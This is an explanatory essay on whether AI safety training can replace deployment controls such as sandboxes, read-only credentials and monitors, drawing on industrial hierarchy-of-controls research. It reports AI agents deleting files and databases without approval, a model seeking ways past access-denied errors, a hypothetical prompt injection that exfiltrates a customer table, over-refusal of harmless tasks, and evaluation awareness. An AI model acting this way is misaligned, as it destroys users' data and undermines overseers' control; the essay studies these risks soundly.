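# Model Training and Deployment Controls in AI Safety: Whether One Can Replace the Other

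## What training does and what deployment controls do

AI developers have two broad ways of keeping an AI system from doing harm. One is model-level training, which changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it tends to behave safely. The other is deployment-level controls, which are safeguards outside the weights that limit, check or record what the running system does. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* similarly separates specialised safety training from sandboxing and configurable network access. Large developers use both but differ over which should provide most of the protection.

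Suppose a company sets up a coding agent that can read its files, run commands on a computer and query its production database, the live one that holds customers' orders. The agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program called the harness. The model writes a command as text, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, sometimes hundreds of times before the job ends. An engineer asks the agent to clear out old test accounts. It might delete only those accounts, or it might also delete real customers whose names contain the word "test". Or it might copy the customer table to an outside website because an attacker had planted an instruction in a file it read during the task, a trick known as prompt injection.

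Such errors have happened. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July 2026, to delete three remote virtual machines. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model could not find them, ran a destructive clean-up on three others without the user's approval, and later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. Developers also complained that the same model had deleted whole operational databases, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), though this incident-log entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage.

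### How training changes a model

Safety training begins with a pretrained model, one that has already learned to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller set of chosen material. In supervised fine-tuning the developer pairs each prompt with a written target answer. For the coding agent, a prompt might be the request to clear out test accounts, and the target a reply in which the agent lists the matching rows and asks for confirmation before deleting anything. The training program then measures how much probability the model gives to the target, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one):

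loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the target, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given everything before it. The program shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole set of examples. Answers resembling the targets become more probable, and the developer hopes this also happens for prompts that were not in the set.

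Another model can write the training targets. For *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), researchers gave harmful prompts to a model that already followed instructions and told it to analyse how and why each request was harmful. They discarded empty or malformed replies, audited a sample from each category of harm, and trained a pretrained model on the remaining replies. But *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many such examples made models reject harmless queries, which in a coding agent would mean, for example, refusing to delete a temporary file.

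Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of written answers. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores each attempt, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more probable and low-scoring behaviour less so. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a case similar to the agent above. Earlier models for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made mid-task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model when it left those edits alone. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that scores for avoiding destructive actions rose from 66% to 76% to 88%, and comments that 12% is still a lot of destruction. The test creates conflicts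 on purpose, so the 12% doesn't estimate how often the model acts destructively in ordinary use. OpenAI also added cautionary instructions to the product, so training may not account for the whole rise.

Developers often use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in sequence. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), the researchers began with light supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful prompts and stopped it early to keep the model's answers varied. The example answers had to contain useful habits of reasoning, even if they were not perfectly safe, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes produces.

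### Why the result is a tendency

With either method, the trained model still assigns probability to many possible commands instead of following a fixed rule, and the harness runs whichever command the model generates. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI re-ran 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, its newest flagship, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of the tasks (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged 73 when GPT-5.6 Sol ran the same tasks. Astra's rate is low, but a company running a thousand tasks a day would still see about four such flags a week.

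Training also covers only a sample of the situations an agent will meet. In one OpenAI test, a safety reviewer had just blocked Astra's command, and the model never tried to get around the block. In another, Astra met an ordinary warning, such as an access-denied error, and looked for a way past it in 19% of runs. The stakes in the second test were mostly low and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards, but the difference shows that a trained habit can carry over unevenly from one kind of restriction to another. OpenAI cautions that a test without failures does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

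The effect of safety training also depends on the starting model. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), the same supervised safety training helped one reasoning model considerably but raised the safety score of another, Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, by only 0.02. The paper attributes this to differences in the models' architecture and pretraining data. A company therefore cannot assume that training that worked on last year's model will work on its replacement.

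Later training can weaken the effects of safety training, even when its purpose is unrelated to safety, as when a company fine-tunes a coding agent on its own code. For *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemini-2.0-flash on harmless code-generation examples. The model's success rate on one set of agent tasks rose by 33%, but on a test of risky code, attacks succeeded 28% more often and refusals fell by 17%. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) is more encouraging, since 84% of the gains from safety training survived a later round of training for helpfulness. Part of the difference may be that the Gemini researchers relied on Google's existing safety training, whereas those in the second study first gave their agents strong safety training of their own. Neither result supports treating a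 trained tendency as permanent.

### Sandboxes, access limits and monitoring

An agent's text has no effect until another program acts on it, and most deployment controls apply at that point.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. When Codex works in the cloud, OpenAI runs it in a container, in effect a separate computer, with network access off by default. On a user's own machine, the operating system confines its edits to the current project folder. Users can allow network access to chosen sites when a task requires it. In this sandbox, Codex could still ruin the project it is working on, but it could not edit a payroll folder outside that project or, with outbound traffic blocked, send customer data to a stranger. These limits apply whether the agent is following a planted instruction or making its own error.

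A sandbox can limit the damage from a model's mistakes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that GPT-5.6 deleted user files in "a handful" of cases, all tied to a mode that gives the model full access with no sandbox. OpenAI called this an honest mistake by the model, and responded by steering users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards. Outsiders usually have little information for judging how good a sandbox is. In *30th May 2026*, the programmer Willison (2026) complained that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, and praised Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for one exception.

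A sandbox does little to protect the production database, because the agent has to connect to it to do its job. The database has to be protected by access limits, which restrict what an agent may use or who may use a model. The company can give the agent a database account with read-only rights, so that the server rejects any deletion however the agent words it. It can issue a credential that opens only two tables and expires at the end of the session, or keep the credential out of the sandbox altogether. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a credential kept outside the sandbox can't be stolen through the agent, whether by a user, an attacker or the model. These limits make the agent less useful. An agent with read-only rights can list the old test accounts, but a person has to delete them.

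Other controls limit what each user can access. The company might let only its database engineers start a session with write access. AI developers also restrict access by user on a larger scale, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes one such restriction.

Monitoring means checking a model's actions or reasoning, by software or people, in order to block or investigate them. Timing matters a lot because some checks happen before an action and others after it. In Codex's Auto-review feature, a second model judges certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks the unsafe ones before they execute. Human approval also happens beforehand, with the harness waiting until a person clicks "allow", although Anthropic found that its users approved nearly everything and paid less attention as the requests mounted. Alerts can come after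 the action. For its own training runs and tests, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in its monitoring system. For the most serious flags, it pages staff, who should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Deleting a database takes seconds, so an alert of this kind would come too late to prevent the first deletion, though it might prevent later ones.

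Some systems mix these forms. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the monitor on Astra's public deployment reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a session, which may interrupt legitimate work.

### System prompts and classifiers

A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's request, such as an instruction to ask before deleting any record. Developers can change it quickly because the model's weights stay the same, and OpenAI gives this as a reason for putting GPT-5.6's rules on asking for confirmation in the system prompt. But the prompt can't block a deletion by itself, because the database server doesn't receive it. It works only to the extent that training has made the model follow instructions.

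A system prompt can still reduce bad outcomes substantially. In OpenAI's adversarial workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bad outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases without a confirmation policy and 8.0% with one. Astra's rates were 3.4% and 3.0%, so there were far fewer bad outcomes for the policy to prevent. (Astra is also new in other respects, so the fall from 18.8% to 3.4% doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.) Prompts can also make behaviour worse. According to The Decoder, OpenAI told users that GPT-5.6 was more destructive when instructed to be especially persistent. In terms of reliability, a system prompt should therefore be grouped with training, even though it doesn't change the model's weights.

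A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, such as safe and unsafe commands. Developers train it, but when it checks a separate agent it is a deployment control, because training the classifier doesn't change the agent's weights. Anthropic groups classifiers with training and system prompts in a "model layer" that shapes only what an agent "tends to do". That grouping is based on reliability rather than location, and it is a fair warning because a classifier catches most but not all of what it should, whereas a read-only account rejects every deletion. GPT-5.6 uses classifiers that are even closer to the border between training and deployment controls, since they monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer halfway through.

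### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic splits an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do, which it calls the blast radius. In the simplest form, expected harm is the product of the two.

| Measure | Effect on the coding agent | Mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Makes a destructive command less probable | Likelihood |
| System prompt | Tells the agent to ask before deleting | Likelihood |
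| Limits on who may use the agent | Leave fewer people able to misdirect it | Likelihood |
| Automatic blocking, human approval | Stop some bad commands before they run | Likelihood |
| Sandbox with network limits | Confines file damage to one folder and keeps data in | Damage |
| Narrow or read-only credentials | Make the database reject deletions | Damage |
| Alerts | Cut short a run of harmful commands | Damage |

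Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a year, and one task in a thousand produces a command that would wipe the customer table. The table would be wiped ten times a year. Training that makes the command ten times rarer would reduce that to once a year, but the whole table would still be lost that one time. With read-only credentials, the agent would still issue the command ten times a year, but the table would never be wiped. The agent could still read every record, though, and could leak them if the network is open.

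The comparison makes the credentials look better than they are in one respect, because the engineer will eventually want an agent that writes to the database. The company then has to grant the dangerous permission and rely on the model's tendency to use it well, plus whatever monitoring can catch in time. Anthropic accepts this and says that the model layer must compensate where environmental defences are not available, but it still generally advises designing for containment first and steering the model's behaviour second. OpenAI describes the model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend, as the main tool in a large public deployment, and writes that "There is no substitute for this." The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI was comparing alignment with monitoring rather than with containment, and it ships Codex in a sandbox.

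Training can substitute for controls on the coding agent only if the company could remove a control, such as the read-only account, and use better training to keep both the expected harm and the worst case unchanged. Industrial safety practice ranks engineered barriers above measures that depend on behaviour, which is a reason to doubt that training can do this.

Whether investing in training weakens investment in controls is a separate question from whether training can replace them. A company that watches its agent behave well for six months may widen the agent's permissions or put off work on the sandbox, even if nobody there believes that training can adequately replace controls. Anthropic now routinely grants Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it says it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. It also reports that containment has taken more of its engineering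 effort than supervising the agent has, so a company can evidently widen access and invest more in controls at the same time, though it would take more evidence to show whether companies usually do.

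## How industry ranks safety controls, and the evidence for the ranking

Industry ranks safety controls in a five-level hierarchy of controls: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. A manager who follows it starts with elimination and moves down only when a higher level isn't feasible or leaves too much risk.

### Five levels on one roof

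A warehouse might have an air-conditioning unit on its flat roof, eight metres above the ground. A technician who goes up every month to change the filters could fall over the edge or through a skylight.

Elimination removes the hazard. If the architect puts the unit on the ground beside the warehouse, the technician never has to climb. Substitution replaces the hazard with a smaller one. It suits chemicals better than heights (a painter can switch to a less toxic solvent), but the owner could swap brittle skylights for panels that bear a person's weight. Substitution ranks below elimination because the substitute may carry its own hazard.

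An engineering control leaves the hazard in place and puts something physical between it and people. On this roof, that means a permanent guardrail along the edge and steel grilles over the skylights. Administrative controls change how people work. The company might require a permit for each visit, forbid visits in high wind, paint a line two metres from the edge, and train technicians to stay behind it.

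Personal protective equipment ranks last. In this example, it is a harness with a line that clips to an anchor on the roof. The harness stops a fall only after it has begun, and only if the technician has put it on correctly, clipped the line to a sound anchor and left enough clear space below.

Machine designers use a shorter version. ISO 12100, the international standard on machine safety, sets out three steps: inherently safe design, then safeguarding and complementary measures such as emergency stops, then information for use. Say a packaging machine has a greasing point three metres up. The designer first tries to move that point to floor level. If the mechanism doesn't allow it, the designer adds a fixed platform with a guardrail, and describes any remaining risk in the manual and on warning signs. The list stops there because training, supervision and harnesses are up to the employer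 who buys the machine.

### Where the ranking came from and who requires it

No one person invented the ranking. During the twentieth century, safety writers increasingly separated measures that act on a hazard from measures that depend on what workers do, and they came to see the first kind as more dependable. Herbert Heinrich, an American who worked in insurance and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931, compared an accident to a row of falling dominoes that can be stopped by removing one. He also blamed most accidents on unsafe acts, an idea that contributed to behaviour-based safety. In the 1970s William Haddon, a physician who had run the US government's road safety agency, described injury as a transfer of energy to the body and listed ten ways to interrupt it. The first was to prevent the energy from building up at all, for example by staying on the ground to avoid a fall.

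The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) promotes the five-level version, which most people know as a coloured triangle. In 2007 it launched Prevention through Design, a programme that urges architects, engineers and manufacturers to deal with hazards before anything gets built. Timing matters a lot for the top level, because moving the air-conditioning unit costs almost nothing at the drawing stage and much more after construction.

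Several laws impose a version of the order. The European Union's Framework Directive of 1989 requires employers to avoid risks where they can, to combat the rest at source, and to prefer protection that covers everyone over protection that each worker wears. It lists instructions to workers last. Britain's Work at Height Regulations 2005 require employers first to avoid work at height, then to prevent falls, and then to limit the distance and consequences of any fall that could still happen. ISO 45001, the voluntary international standard for safety management, includes all five levels.

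American law is less uniform. The federal rule on respirators requires employers to try engineering controls such as ventilation first, where feasible. But for many fall hazards in construction, the federal rule lets employers choose between guardrails, safety nets and harnesses, although the hierarchy ranks harnesses last.

### Why measures that depend on people rank low

The upper levels remove or block the hazard, while the lower levels need somebody to act correctly every time. If a company's technicians make 1,000 roof visits a year and clip on properly in 99% of them, they make ten visits without protection. A guardrail in good condition protects them on all 1,000. It also protects untrained people, such as a manager who comes up to inspect a leak.

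Lapses also tend to come at bad moments, because a technician is most likely to skip the harness when tired, late or trying to beat the rain. They are also hard to detect. An inspector can learn a guardrail's condition by testing it once a year, but someone has to watch technicians to learn whether they clip on, and technicians may behave differently while being watched. How far this reasoning applies to trained AI models needs a separate argument.

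Critics object that this case for the ranking rests on reasoning rather than measurement. They are right about the top of the ranking, where elimination comes first almost by definition. A worker who never goes onto a roof can't fall from it, and no trial could show otherwise. Lower down, the reasoning doesn't guarantee that a particular guardrail prevents more injuries than a strict rule about harnesses. It applies to controls that work as intended, but an employer has to choose based on how well they will work in practice.

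Strict rules about protective equipment can work very well. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) describes a Norwegian metalworking site that made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who kept breaking the rule after two warnings. Eye injuries fell 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and were still low ten years later. The measure combined the two lowest levels of the hierarchy. This was a single site with no comparison group, and few employers enforce a rule so strictly, but the result shows that a measure's level in the hierarchy doesn't determine how well it will work.

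### How behaviour-based safety works

The hierarchy would be harder to defend if programmes aimed at behaviour regularly cut injuries as much as physical changes do. Defenders of behaviour-based safety say they do, and often cite Guastello's *Do We Really Know How Well Our Occupational Accident Prevention Programs Work?* (1993), which covered 53 studies. On average, behavioural programmes reduced accidents by about 60% and engineering changes by 29%. But those averages come from seven studies of behavioural programmes and four of engineering changes, which dealt with different hazards in different workplaces, so they are a poor guide to how well each approach would work against the same hazard.

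A behavioural programme begins with a short list of acts that affect safety. For the roof technicians, one might be clipping on before stepping off the ladder. The team defines each act precisely enough that two observers would score it the same way. Observers then watch ordinary jobs and record how often people do each act. If the initial rate is 60%, the team might post that figure on a chart, agree on a goal of 80%, and have colleagues or supervisors comment on what they see and praise improvement.

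The method has a sound psychological basis. Clipping on takes time and almost never visibly prevents anything, so a technician who skips it normally finishes earlier and faces no penalty. Feedback gives the safe act a prompt reward too. Counting acts also shows change sooner than counting injuries, since a small firm may go years without a serious fall but can see within weeks whether more people are clipping on. But praise won't reduce injuries if the listed behaviour has little to do with how people get hurt.

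### Where injuries fell

By 2000, researchers had published numerical data from at least 83 evaluations of behavioural programmes. Only 33 gave figures for injuries or accidents, and 32 of those reported a reduction, although some of the reductions were small enough to be due to chance.

The largest study is Krause, Seymour and Sloat (1999), *Long-term evaluation of a behavior-based method for improving safety performance*. It combined 73 interrupted time series, one for each site, covering 39,664 workers in total. An interrupted time series measures the same workplace repeatedly before and after a change. Injury rates were 26% below their starting level in the first year, 42% in the second and 69% in the fifth.

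A 69% reduction would rival most engineering controls, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell how much of it the programme caused. Each site was compared with its own earlier record, so the figure includes the effect of anything else that improved over five years, such as new machinery or a general decline in injuries across the industry. The sites had also chosen to adopt the method, which suggests that their managers cared about safety and may have been taking other steps to improve it. Sites took part for up to five years, so the later averages may come from fewer of them, perhaps those where the programme was going well. Krause had also co-founded a consultancy that sold such programmes.

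A safety programme can also appear to work because it began after an unusually bad year. A depot that normally has about twelve injuries a year might have twenty by bad luck. If managers respond by starting a programme and the count returns to twelve the next year, the records will show a 40% fall even if the programme did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is a particular danger in safety research because programmes often start in response to a run of injuries.

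Some studies did have comparison groups. At a utility company, accidents fell by about 78% in the group with the programme and rose by 50% in the group without it. In a shipyard, eye injuries fell by 7.48 per 100 workers where supervisors used behavioural methods and by 1.16 elsewhere. On Finnish building sites, the accident rate during the programme was 94 per 100 workers at the site with it and 166 at the site without it. After the programme ended, the rates were 47 and 55, so most of the gap had closed. Dyreborg and colleagues rate the Finnish study at high risk of bias because the people assessing the outcome knew which site had the programme and the study may have reported its results selectively.

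The gains may also depend on continuing the programme. In a vehicle maintenance department with 55 workers, lost-time injuries fell from 3.0 a month to 0.4 during a programme of training and feedback, then rose to 1.8 after it ended. A guardrail needs inspection, but it doesn't depend on continued feedback to workers.

Another shipyard planned to have teams in three departments identify safety problems, set goals and report progress, and to compare them with departments that would join later. The waiting departments saw the early results and demanded to join at once. By the time all ten departments and about 900 workers were taking part, the yard's accident rate had more than halved. This is encouraging, but there were no departments left to compare against. The teams had also fixed problems they found, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from changes in behaviour and how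 much from the fixes. A good observation programme can find a missing guardrail, but whether such programmes more often lead companies to build guardrails or to put off building them is a question about how companies spend their money.

### Injuries that go unreported

Nearly all of this research relies on reported injuries, and programmes that reward low injury counts give people a reason not to report them. In one Swedish company, each group of drivers received 200 kronor per vehicle and lost 100 or 200 kronor for every accident, with the remainder going towards a party or a trip. Reported accidents fell by about a quarter, but hiding an accident would have protected the group's money, and Dyreborg and colleagues could not rule out that drivers did this. Behaviour-based programmes that reward safe acts instead of low counts avoid the most obvious form of this incentive.

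Serious injuries are harder to conceal, so they can help check for under-reporting. When Finnish farmers could earn lower insurance premiums by making fewer claims, claims fell in every category up to 29 days off work, but not for injuries that kept people off for 30 days or more. This pattern is consistent with some under-reporting but doesn't prove it. If farmers were hiding injuries, claims for the mildest ones should have fallen most, but they fell by 16.3%, while claims for absences of 7 to 13 days fell by 19.5%.

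Studies of physical changes have the same problem. In another study, a hospital brought in mobile lifts for moving patients, and reported injuries immediately dropped by 44%. But staff rarely used the lifts, and at about the same time the hospital had started charging each clinical unit for its own work injuries. The reviewers thought suppressed reporting explained the drop better than the lifts did.

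### Safety training

Training is the administrative control with the most research behind it. For *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (2012), Robson, Stephenson and colleagues looked for randomised trials that measured workers before and after training, a stronger design than most of the behavioural studies used. According to Occupational Health at Work's *OSH training* (2012), the 22 papers gave strong evidence that training improves workers' behaviour, but insufficient evidence about its effect on health and injuries. Hands-on exercises and simulations were not clearly more effective than lectures and videos.

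"Insufficient" means that training may still reduce injuries, but the review could not confirm that safer behaviour leads to fewer injuries, which is the step that matters here. In *Training promotes safer practices* (2012), the Institute for Work & Health, the lead author's own institute, advises employers to provide training as part of a larger programme and warns that training alone will not necessarily prevent injuries.

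### Comparing the levels

The broadest test of the ranking is a review by Dyreborg and colleagues of 100 studies covering 120 interventions, from needle designs to safety laws. They concluded that engineering controls prevent more accidents than other approaches, especially when workers don't have to decide whether to use them. Individual coaching and feedback had little or no effect in the short term. Safety training had no clear effect in the short term and a moderate effect after a year or more, though the evidence was limited.

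Most of the results are ratios of injuries with the new measure to injuries without it. Some studies compare rates and others odds, but either way 1 means no difference and 0.28 means a 72% reduction. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval. If it includes 1, the study can't rule out that the measure had no effect.

| Measure | Where and how studied | Ratio | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
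| Tree-cutting machines replace chainsaws | West Virginia logging firms, against firms without the machines | 0.27 (0.14–0.52) | No random allocation |
| Redesigned production line | Paper mill, against another department | 0.44 (0.26–0.74) | Accidents had been about six times as frequent as in the other department |
| Safer needles, old ones removed | Hospital, repeated measurements | 0.49 (0.43–0.56) | Staff received training too |
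| Safer needles, old ones still available | 800-bed Texas hospital, repeated measurements | 0.78 (0.65–0.93) | Reviewers rated the study low quality |
| Injection needles with a safety device | Hospital staff, randomised | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) | Too imprecise to show an effect |
| Eight hours of training, site visits and incentives | West Virginia logging firms, repeated measurements | 1.00 (0.44–2.27) | Could hide a large effect either way |
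| Counselling and group discussion | Randomised, one to three years | 0.52 (0.29–0.93) | Very few studies |

The best evidence for the hierarchy comes from the two logging studies, both done in the same state. Replacing chainsaw work with machines cut injuries by almost three quarters, while a programme of training, visits and incentives had no measurable effect. The comparison is imperfect because the firms that bought the machines may have been richer or better run, and the interval for the training programme is wide enough to include a halving of injuries.

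The needle studies show more directly why it matters whether staff can keep using the old needles. When hospitals introduced safer needles and removed the old ones, injuries fell by 51% in one case and 80% in another. At the Texas hospital, which left the old devices in the cupboards, injuries fell by 22%. Staff there could choose the familiar needles, so the protection still depended partly on their behaviour.

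Two US safety requirements show a similar contrast. After a law required hospitals to adopt safer needle devices, needlestick injuries fell by 32% (interval 30% to 34%). The results of a federal rule requiring training for surface miners were less convincing. Permanently disabling injuries fell, but other types of injury didn't follow the same pattern, and the reviewers did not credit the rule with the decline.

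Some results in the same review fit the hierarchy less well. A randomised trial of counselling and group discussion, which aim at attitudes and behaviour, found a significant effect, while the randomised trial of safety needles did not. The pooled result for engineering controls over the first year shows a large effect, 0.28 (0.10–0.75), but it comes from non-randomised studies that differed considerably from one another.

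The claim that automatic controls, which need no decision by workers, do better is also weaker than it sounds. Among studies with comparison groups, automatic controls had a pooled ratio of 0.31. Among studies that tracked one group over time, the ratio was 0.58 for automatic controls and 0.55 for controls that need a decision. These last two estimates very slightly favor the controls that need a decision, and the automatic controls' only advantage is a narrower interval. The reviewers still read this as a sign that automatic controls do better. The direct comparison between hospitals that removed old needles and one that kept them is more persuasive than this pooled comparison.

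Some of the evidence for ranking engineering controls highly comes from measures that most versions of the hierarchy would class as personal protective equipment, the lowest level. The reviewers counted double gloves for surgeons and a new protective uniform for New York firefighters as engineering controls. The gloves cut perforations by about two thirds, and leg burns fell sharply after the uniform was introduced (head burns, which the uniform could not have affected, also fell by 40%). The reviewers also treated elimination and substitution as types of engineering control, and found too little evidence to judge administrative controls. Their review can therefore be used to compare changing physical conditions with changing people's behaviour, but it can't establish that all five levels are in the right order.

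Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. The reviewers found no study of an engineering control on its own in construction, where work at height is routine, so the case for guardrails over harnesses is based mostly on reasoning. Studies of American rules on falls don't provide the missing evidence. Deaths from falls declined after one rule, but construction deaths were already declining. Another study found fewer injuries from falls, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The reviewers argue for extending the hospital results to other industries because "it must be assumed that the substitution principle" applies more widely, which is a reasonable but theoretical assumption.

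Even the review's standard for "strong evidence" is lower than a reader might expect. It requires three high-quality studies with consistent findings, but the reviewers call findings consistent when most estimates point in the same direction, whether or not each is significant. They rated 50 of the 120 interventions as low quality, and their search ended in July 2015. *In Search of Concrete Outcomes* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2020) is more recent but covers only educational interventions, so it doesn't show how education compares with a guardrail.

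A fair comparison also has to consider which injuries each measure is meant to prevent. In one study, new disposal containers for needles and blades cut injuries at the container by 82%, but all injuries from sharp objects by only 15%. Engineering controls usually deal with one hazard, whereas behavioural programmes and general training often aim at every injury in the workplace. A container that prevents most of the injuries it targets can therefore seem ineffective when judged by a hospital's total injuries for the year. Training can also seem ineffective, because it doesn't address any particular hazard.

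The evidence gives good support to the hierarchy's main distinction between changing the physical situation and asking people to behave differently. It gives little support to the exact order of the levels, and none to the idea that every engineering control works better than every behavioural one.

### Where engineering controls fall short

Physical controls can fail without anyone noticing. A guardrail may rust at its fixings, or a contractor may remove a section to haul up an air-conditioning unit and never put it back. Technicians may then keep leaning over an edge they believe is safe. Even a control that requires no decision from technicians therefore depends on the maintenance department to decide when to inspect it and to inspect it properly.

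People also avoid equipment that slows them down. Patient lifts can protect nurses' backs, but a nurse has to fetch the lift, and with a patient waiting it may be quicker to lift by hand. At a second site in the study of mobile lifts, a medical centre, injuries barely changed (a ratio of 1.01). Staff in another lift programme struggled to find storage space, funding dwindled, and nobody was responsible for maintaining the equipment. Injuries fell while managers were introducing that programme but fell less afterwards, much as behavioural programmes lose effect once their observers leave.

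Many controls are partly physical and partly behavioural. Under the lockout/tagout rule, workers in American factories must cut the power to a machine and fix a lock or a tag to the switch before repairing the machine. Unlike a guardrail, the lock or tag has to be put on before every repair. One careful study found no fall in deaths attributable to the rule (a ratio of 1.05, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.27), and the researchers suspected that many firms weren't complying. The reliability of such a measure depends mostly on the procedure, though it is easily classed as an engineering control because it involves hardware.

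Most workplaces combine controls from different levels. Dyreborg and colleagues found that programmes with several components tended to do better when one of them was an engineering control. One hospital combined safer needles and new disposal systems with administrative rules, and kept needlestick injuries about 70% lower for six years. A programme in other hospitals cut slips and falls by 58% with new flooring, ice removal, awareness campaigns and slip-resistant shoes for the staff most at risk. It usually isn't possible to separate the effects of the components in such studies. A study of nail guns in American house-building was able to do so because it recorded each worker's trigger type and whether they had been trained. Injuries fell by 43% over four years as safer triggers and training both spread, and safer triggers prevented more injuries than training did in every year.

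Combining controls is sometimes unavoidable. The crew that installs the guardrail on the warehouse roof has to work beside an open edge until the last section is in place, so they rely on harnesses and the training to use them.

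## Where model training falls in the industrial ranking

The hierarchy of controls was designed for hazards such as open edges, toxic solvents and moving blades, and it has no entry for training an AI model. An AI agent resembles a worker in some ways and a machine in others. If it is treated as a worker, training is an administrative control and ranks near the bottom. If it is treated as a machine, training changes the hazard itself and ranks near the top, beside substitution or inherently safe design.

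Safety engineers also divide AI controls into intrinsic ones, built into the model, and extrinsic ones, placed around it. Training is intrinsic and a sandbox is extrinsic. Lu and Bengio (2026) point out in *AI Safety* that the division depends on what someone is assessing, which may be a bare model or an agent that includes guardrails. A company that buys a finished coding agent may see the vendor's sandbox as part of the product, while the vendor sees it as something added to the model. The boundary around the weights is the one that matters for whether training can replace other controls.

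### The model as a worker

Training a coding agent resembles training staff, and rewarding its safe acts is close to what observers do in a behaviour-based safety programme. After training, the production database still holds the customers' records, and the agent still has a credential that can delete them. Training changes how the agent works but adds no barrier between the agent and the records, so it belongs with the other administrative controls on the fourth of the five levels.

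The comparison with worker training understates the strengths of model training in some ways. A warehouse has to train each technician separately, and some will forget what they learned. Every copy of a model has the same weights, which don't change with working conditions such as bad weather or a long shift.

### The model as a machine

Fitting a robot arm with a weaker motor so that it can't crush a hand changes the machine, so it isn't an administrative control. Adjusting a model's weights before release also changes the product. A company that moves its coding agent from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, which is flagged less often, is making something like a substitution.

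US guidance on AI in the workplace gives this reading some support. According to Lab Manager, a trade magazine, NIOSH separates "work design controls" from "software design controls". Employers and end users are responsible for the first, such as human oversight and updated procedures. Developers have to implement the second, which include alignment evaluations. CDC's *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* recommends that developers and safety practitioners carry out these evaluations together. Work on the model therefore falls to the manufacturer, as machine design does. But that doesn't settle its rank, because manufacturers also write warning labels, which rank below machine design.

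The robot arm also differs from most trained models in that its weaker motor removes an ability, while safety training usually leaves the ability in place and makes its use less likely. A coding model that had never learned any database commands would be closer to the robot arm. In safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use), relying on a missing ability is called an argument from inability. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), by McDermid, Jia and Habli, summarises it as the claim that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. A company could not make that claim about a coding agent whose job includes deleting records.

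### Verification

Whichever comparison one prefers, training deserves a high rank if, like engineered measures, it can be checked, stays in place, and holds up under pressure.

An engineer can check a read-only database account fairly easily by reading its list of permissions and then trying a deletion on every table. A model has no such list. Its habit of asking before deleting is spread over a vast number of weights, and nobody can read it from them, so developers infer it from samples of behaviour.

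Sampling gives weak guarantees about rare events. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs. These bounds hold only if the tests resemble the agent's real work. They fail if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

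Interpretability research, the study of what a network's internal parts do, may eventually help. The CDC suggests that it might one day turn a black box into "a machine with an understandable safety profile". Until then, training does not meet the verification test that a weaker motor easily meets.

Extrinsic controls can be hard to verify too. A sandbox is a large piece of software with its own bugs, and Lu and Bengio describe tests in which a configuration error left machines connected to the internet although the agents had been told the machines were not. An engineer could have found that error with a simple connection test, but no equally simple test would reveal a gap in a model's training.

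### Persistence

A model retains its training better than people retain most instruction, as long as its weights stay fixed. Changing the weights can weaken the training's effects. Fine-tuning Gemini on harmless code weakened its refusals, although in other agents most of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. A company that fine-tunes its agent therefore has to test it again.

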